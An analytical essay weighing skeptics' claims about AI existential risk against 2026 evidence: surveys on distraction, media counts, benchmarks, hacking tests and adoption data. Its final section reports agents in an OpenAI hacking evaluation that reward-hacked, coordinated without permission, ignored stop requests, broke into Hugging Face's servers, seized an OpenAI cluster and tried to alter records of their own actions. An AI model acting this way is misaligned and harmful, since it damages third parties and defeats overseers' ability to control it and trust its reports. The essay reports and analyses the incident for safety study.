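Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. In their view, many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, whose members use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks that people can develop safety protocols for.

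James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the label works like a conspiracy theory and ignores the left-wing tradition within transhumanism. The history behind the acronym is partly right. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report, has close ties to effective altruism. But the label covers both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to stop anyone from building it.

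The charge, like Bender and Hanna's complaint about the field's origins in fantasy, doesn't show that any step of the extinction argument is wrong. It matters more when the argument depends on values. Some longtermists count the trillions of people who might live in the future, which can make even a tiny chance of extinction outweigh almost any present harm. Readers who reject this way of counting have good reason to give present harms more weight. But an estimate as high as Marcus's is worrying even without counting future people.

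### Whether warnings serve as advertising

Marcus cites Google's misleading chatbot video as evidence on share prices. The example shows that boasting can raise them, but a warning is a different kind of statement and could also frighten customers or regulators.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the complaint into parts. For each supposed effect of extinction talk, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it draws attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled in the year after 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction also increased. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both. That is the simpler explanation, though it doesn't rule out some additional effect of the warnings. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause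 letter, so he has a stake in the answer.)

Companies might also talk about extinction to influence regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose argument Swoboda and colleagues summarize, says that companies talk about existential risk to look careful and reduce the pressure to fix harm they already cause. Rosen instead suspects that large companies want strict rules to keep out small rivals. There was a partial test in 2024, when California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Their opposition counts against Rosen's theory but is what we would expect if Thorstad is right, since a company that looks careful can ask to police itself.

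Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2024 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about safety risks. If OpenAI saw talk of danger as free publicity, it would have had less reason to do this, although it might welcome its own warnings and still fear those of its staff. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries have usually played down the dangers of their products.

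Many of the people who warn of extinction don't work for AI companies. Bostrom and Russell wrote their books as academics, and the signatories of the May 2023 statement on extinction included academics, politicians and philanthropists as well as executives. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year to criticize the industry more freely. These people may be wrong, and some have funding or reputations tied to the subject, but a wish to sell chatbots doesn't explain their warnings.

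Resignations are better evidence of sincerity when the person gives something up. According to the British magazine Prospect, the researcher Jacob Coxon set off the September 2026 debate by leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Employees had also made their concerns public in a letter in July 2026. People who sign a letter and keep their jobs usually give up less than those who resign, but they still risk annoying their employer.

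Marcus complained in 2024 that no signatory had slowed down, but some companies did in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. These delays are more convincing evidence of concern than a signature because they postpone sales and give rivals time to catch up.

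A company's conduct still can't settle its motive. A company that had just suffered a public failure might delay its next product to avoid lawsuits, or because the product didn't work well enough. Suppose a reader thinks a company's warnings are equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If a sincere company would delay 90 percent of the time here and a cynical one 60 percent, the delay raises the probability of sincerity only from 50 to 60 percent. Continuing to build AI doesn't prove insincerity either, because an executive may believe that AI is dangerous and that a rival would build it less carefully. Executives may also believe their own marketing. Prospect suggests that technology companies have promoted the myth of their special genius so well that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

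### Whether warnings make people care less about present harms

The best evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one study.

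Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risk. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In the final study, they separately rated whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

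People in the final study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi report the effect of the existential headlines as a difference from the control group. Because they tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance, they also adjusted the p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

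| Rating after reading existential headlines | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
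| Immediate harm is likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would matter | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would matter | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and mostly left their worry about immediate harm unchanged or slightly higher. The exception was in May, when worry about immediate harm fell by 0.42 points, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't recur in June, when the results were precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The article's title is therefore a little too strong. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction.

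The design also leaves some kinds of distraction untested. Participants read a few headlines and answered immediately, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. Ratings also don't capture trade-offs, because someone can rate every danger highly, whereas time and money spent on one danger aren't available for another. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks and offered them a petition on responsible AI, but they based their main conclusion on the ratings.

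The June study partly replicated the earlier two, and no other team appears to have published a replication. In a related preprint with a compatible conclusion, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the scenario to their own lives. They say public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public engagement with AI, so the preprint is less independent than Hoes and Gilardi's work. But if they are right, extinction talk is too weak to capture the public's attention.

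Some safety advocates have overread the result. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the distraction claim as simply untrue. It makes a good point about bias, though, since Hoes had described existential risk as "sci-fi doom" on social media, and any sympathies she had probably lay with the skeptics. Hoes summarizes the result more carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

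### News coverage

Newspapers could still neglect present harms even if their readers did not. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published from January 2022 to October 2024, that reported at least one negative effect of AI. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the effects into categories, and an article could fall into several.

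| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, including overreliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks, including sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of articles and left-leaning outlets in 6.8 percent. Societal and legal risks were the most common in every region, so journalists have not replaced coverage of present harms with coverage of extinction. But Bender and Hanna's complaint about climate looks stronger, since articles on existential risk outnumbered those on environmental risk by almost four to one.

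These percentages are rough. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. The model's labels often differed from those of human readers, so the researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases that people had found. The categories they dropped included the concentration of power, one of the skeptics' main concerns. The count also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item inside the paper. Most importantly, a share of total coverage can't show that stories about extinction crowd out others. That would require evidence that growing coverage of extinction reduced coverage of, say, biased software.

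Other work on press coverage has mixed findings. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of six countries, finds that the safety and failures of AI systems are among the less-covered subjects. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading US newspapers, finds that coverage focuses more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites two studies from 2023, one of British headlines and one from Columbia University, that found sensational coverage with many warnings. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a sensational headline can be about cheating students as easily as about extinction.

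The articles Allaham and colleagues studied end almost two years before Coxon resigned. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the debate in September 2026, and that by his count this happens at least once a year. He may be right about that month, but he gives no measurements. Bender complained to Prospect that the press treats industry insiders as experts while it ignores critics or keeps them in a "sceptics box". Counting topics can't test her claim, but counting how often reporters quote each group and challenge what it says could.

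### Money and law

Grants are easier to count, though nobody can observe what foundations would have given if fewer people had worried about extinction. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the extinction statement. It gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. The annual amount rose in both cases. But two recipients are a small sample, and foundations plan grants months ahead, so the money may reflect decisions they made before the warnings became prominent.

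Extinction has reached governments' agendas. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, notes that the subject came up in the White House, in Downing Street and in a president's speech to the European Parliament. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that other international and national bodies were already handling present harms. That is a reasonable division of labor if those bodies get as much political support as the summit did.

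Swoboda and colleagues answer with examples of laws and policies on present harms. President Biden's order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. These examples refute the claim that politicians have stopped caring about present harms, but they don't show how much more politicians would have done without the extinction debate. Swoboda and colleagues allow for "some" distraction, because a developer who cares about bias may spend money on cleaning the training data, and that may do nothing about a system that escapes control.

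*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the question as contested, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A legislator may worry equally about two dangers but have time to hold a hearing on only one. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar at University College London, raises a similar concern in Prospect, saying that rules built around "a future fantasy" lead people to give up on governing the technology they already have. But a frightening story about AI might also persuade a committee to hold a hearing on AI instead of one on another industry.

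A count of hearings, bills and staff hours before and after May 2023, with another technology for comparison, would test the claim better than a survey. Swoboda and colleagues offer individual cases instead, and later cases don't show a simple trade-off either. In autumn 2025, Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and, two weeks later, one on companion chatbots.

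## Benchmarks and trials: the books' capability claims against progress since 2023

The skeptics' claims about what AI can do are easier to check than anyone's motives, because researchers have kept testing new models since the books came out. A claim that models can't do something is disproved if one model does it in a fair test. A prediction that AI won't change the economy quickly has to be checked against evidence from firms, workers and finished products, because a high test score does little to disprove it.

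### What the authors claimed

In September 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote of the ladder of generality that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". Understanding AI also quotes their forecast about computer security: "We have every reason to expect that defenders will continue to have the advantage". A few months earlier they had published an essay on scaling, the practice of improving models by giving them more data and computing power, with the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when."

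Bender and Hanna's answer to whether computers are about to become better than people at everything is "definitely not", according to the publisher's description of *The AI Con*. Marcus has been more specific. In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in the magazine Nautilus, he suggested that bigger neural networks might already be bringing diminishing returns. He has since bet money on his views.

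### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. People with relevant skills do the tasks, mostly programming and machine-learning jobs, while researchers time them. A model then attempts the same tasks. Finally, the researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, *t*:

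P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50 percent horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 0.8. If *k* is 1, it is a quarter of *h*, so a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent has a 4-hour horizon at 80 percent. Both horizons are based on how long the tasks take people, and a model may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

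OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in the months before *AI Snake Oil* came out, had a horizon of about six minutes when METR (2026) remeasured it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, reached 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. A later correction to METR's method lowered recent models' figures by up to 20 percent. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

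METR warned in the same post that its suite had few tasks the newest models could not do. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and called any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) projected that agents would manage a wide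 range of week-long tasks if the trend lasted another two to four years, but on METR's measure, models reached a week in twenty months.

### Puzzles and proofs

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the solver sees a few colored grids before and after a change and must work out the rule. Leading models scored a few percent at most when *The AI Con* came out two months later. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 percent.

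ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best model at launch scored under 1 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Astra scored 99.9 percent the same day with a different harness, the software that feeds a model its task and manages its memory. That harness used features OpenAI had designed. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the 62.7 percent score to compare Astra with other models, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

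FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. When the research organization Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent, and in September 2026 Astra solved 97.6 percent. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch had found errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems and replaced the Tier 4 set with a corrected set of 43. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and had access to many of its problems. These are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the gain, but they can hardly explain all of it.

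The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude is not yet generally accepted. Alpöge released only code in the programming language Lean because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that this statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions.

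Two independent groups announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the code, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 20. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. Alpöge chose the approach and credits Claude with the crucial steps, so the proof, if it stands, is joint work. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that those without one could contain errors.

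### Attack and defense in software

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of its expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any a year earlier. Mythos also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No staff were defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. In September, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out a simulated attack nobody had asked for in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

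Defenders have used the same abilities. Mozilla said in April that it had fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in its Firefox browser, which is the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But Anthropic said that more than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos had found in other software were still unrepaired when it announced the model. Defenders got their head start because Anthropic withheld a dangerous model from the public and gave selected software companies early access. Narayanan and Kapoor consider restricting models a brittle strategy, though they concede that it can buy time.

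Attackers have also benefited from AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, with the model doing most of the work. Apart from the UK institute's results, these reports come from companies with a stake in the products they describe. Nobody has published a reliable count of both the attacks AI made possible and the attacks it prevented. The number of repaired flaws can't substitute for that count, because a single unrepaired flaw may be enough for an attack to succeed.

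### Why high scores can mislead

Programmers once treated SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, as the standard coding test. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that models had seen some of its problems in training, which can raise their scores. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which can lower scores. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

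Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI looked for faster progress across several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics. It warned that the speedup might not extend to work that is harder to check. A correct proof is easier to reward in training than a good research plan.

METR tested this directly in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said he was not surprised.

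In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers is a small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly, but the finding matches METR's.

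Success rates also don't show how a system fails. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks. If one fails the same 20 every time, its owner can learn to avoid giving it those tasks, but if the other fails a different 20 on each run, the owner has to check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan make this distinction in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They borrow from fields such as aviation to divide reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. In tests of 14 models, large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

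Companies' demonstrations need similar care. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. Simple operating systems are a common student exercise, so the agents could have copied an existing one. Kapoor and Narayanan still took the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck.

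### The pace of AI research

Step 2 of the six-step case is that progress may be fast because AI speeds up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor had described automated programming as a process that has gone on for decades, so the speed of AI research is the most important test of their answer to this step. The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October with access to internal data and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

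Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one skeptic as saying the report "is missing too much". METR says the index measures easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave almost no weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast.

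OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. The October rate depended heavily on the job. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users. On these figures, the 50 percent horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) for OpenAI's real work is two or three hours, far below a week.

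The writer Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while Claude Mythos Preview does so on 4-hour tasks in METR's tests. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a skilled newcomer takes, and an expert who knows a project well can work much faster. Naam is right that the task lengths agents reach on tests overstate what they manage in an AI laboratory. His conclusion that progress is far slower than forecast is less certain, because OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

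Faster work by agents also doesn't necessarily mean faster science. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that its scientific results grew in proportion to the hours its agents worked. It also notes that the company's computing power rose over the same period.

### Code, output and adoption

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads. In a 2025 METR trial, sixteen experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their own projects when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A repeat with newer tools suggested a speedup, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because some programmers refused to work without AI.

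US Census surveys show that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents in 2026, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford, found no widespread displacement of workers, but they did find that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent below that of their peers.

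In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two partners bet that US output per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Normal growth is about 2 percent a year. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so they could accept the bet without thinking it likely that they would win.

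### Marcus's wagers

In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022), Marcus and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa challenged Musk's expectation of AGI by 2029. Marcus had listed five tasks, including understanding a film, following a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and said he would concede if AI managed three of them. Musk never took the bet.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, accepted a bet from Marcus on AI progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published in December 2024, lists ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, using about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. A panel of judges decides. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. At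 those odds, the bet was favorable to Brundage only if he was more than about 91 percent confident of winning. Marcus asked readers not to infer his own confidence from the odds.

AI looks close to doing some of the tasks, such as learning almost any new video game within hours, which resembles ARC-AGI-3, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. But three tasks ask for Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. If AI fails those three, it can do at most seven of the ten, and Marcus wins. A reader commented at the time that these tasks went well beyond AGI and that Marcus had got a good deal. A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows forecasters giving Marcus an 83 percent chance.

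Marcus also bet with Nathan Young on how Tesla's robotaxis would progress compared with Waymo's. Forecasters gave Marcus a 66 percent chance of winning in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025), with a result due in March 2027. He has published predictions for 2029, including that pure LLMs will still make stupid errors. Traders gave that prediction a 50 percent chance in a March 2026 copy of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*.

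### Claim by claim

| Claim | Made by | Measure | When made | Latest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger networks may be reaching diminishing returns | Marcus, March 2022 | METR's 50% horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, a year later) | about a working week (press report, November 2026) | refuted so far |
| "Not very high up on the ladder yet" | Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2024 | METR's 50% horizon | about 6 minutes (GPT-4o) | about a working week (press report, November 2026) | too vague to test |
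| Defenders will keep the advantage | Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2024 | UK institute's expert hacking exercises | none solved | 73% (April 2026) | undecided |
| AI will do fewer than 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027 | Marcus, December 2024 | panel of judges | forecasters favored Marcus, 83% | no ruling yet | undecided |
| AI will spread slowly | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | share of US firms using AI | 18% (eight months before the latest figure) | 22% (2026) | holds so far |
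| Computers are not about to be better at everything | Bender and Hanna, May 2025 | METR's AI-designed tests | not measured | none useful (November 2026) | holds so far |
| Tesla's robotaxis against Waymo's | Marcus, by June 2025 | terms of his bet with Young | forecasters favored Marcus, 66% | result due March 2027 | undecided |

Bender and Hanna's answer is correct, but "everything" is a very demanding standard for their opponents to meet. A system could surpass every human hacker and mathematician and still design poor tests, and the extinction argument doesn't require a machine that excels at everything. Their statement that there is no solid evidence of progress toward general intelligence has held up less well. In half a year, the best score on games built to resist memorized answers rose from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent. They could reply that the games are far simpler than life,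 but they would then need to say in advance which test would change their minds.

Marcus was wrong to suggest that returns were already diminishing, at least by this measure. His complaint about reliability has held up much better, and the Princeton tests support it.

The slow-adoption claim holds because it is about organizations, which have behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. It doesn't imply that models are weak, and citing low adoption as evidence that AI can't do much is a different argument. The ladder claim is consistent with almost any result because Narayanan and Kapoor never named a task that a system on the next rung could do and today's systems can't. The essay on scaling has a similar fault, since its prediction that scaling will end someday can't be proved wrong by any particular date.

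## Incidents: AI agents that acted outside their instructions in 2026

Benchmarks measure what an AI system can do when someone asks it to. Several of the books also make a claim about what AI will not do, which is to act against people on its own. Bender and Hanna treat that idea as fiction about machines with minds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect owners to correct a misbehaving system long before they trust it with anything important. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to. (An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer, without a person approving each one.)

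### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Many tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no way to reach the flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that ExploitGym's developers put the share at 30 to 40 percent. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another.

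On July 8, agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few percent took part, but most of the others never found the message board. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them joined in, some perhaps only briefly. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

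The agents divided up the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some pressed agents with little computing budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but help the group. The agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop.

On July 10, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and it posted them to the board. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. Over the following six days, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

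Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) puts the total at about 17,600 actions and says five customer datasets were affected. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

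Anthropic's Claude models also broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports Anthropic's explanation that the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise because their instructions said there was no internet access. Brangham and Norris of PBS News report a similar event at Meta.

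### What the investigators concluded

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. But they had also read the published ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent got the flag by exploiting the intended flaw. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI gives more weight to a search for answers, though it agrees that the agents kept going because they believed there was a second check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

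OpenAI blames reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It found that its training had encouraged reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program obtained the original and copied it, and training then reinforced the copying. Reward hacking rose during training that contributed to the research model. This is the most direct evidence about where the behavior came from, but it is OpenAI's own account, because METR's investigation did not cover training.

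Judging by their written reasoning, the agents probably did not simply misunderstand their instructions, which allowed them to exploit only the intended flaw. During the attack, one agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," then observed that the attack might still achieve the goal. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent succeeded in small, obvious tests. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people, but human investigators rely on the same records.

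METR's evidence also has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the detailed findings about motive.

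### The safety researchers' reading

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several mitigating factors, including that the safeguards were switched off and that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, but it still calls the attack a textbook case of misalignment. It argues that a model trained only to predict text mostly imitates people, but training it to complete tasks teaches it to pursue success, sometimes in ways its makers never wanted. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last.

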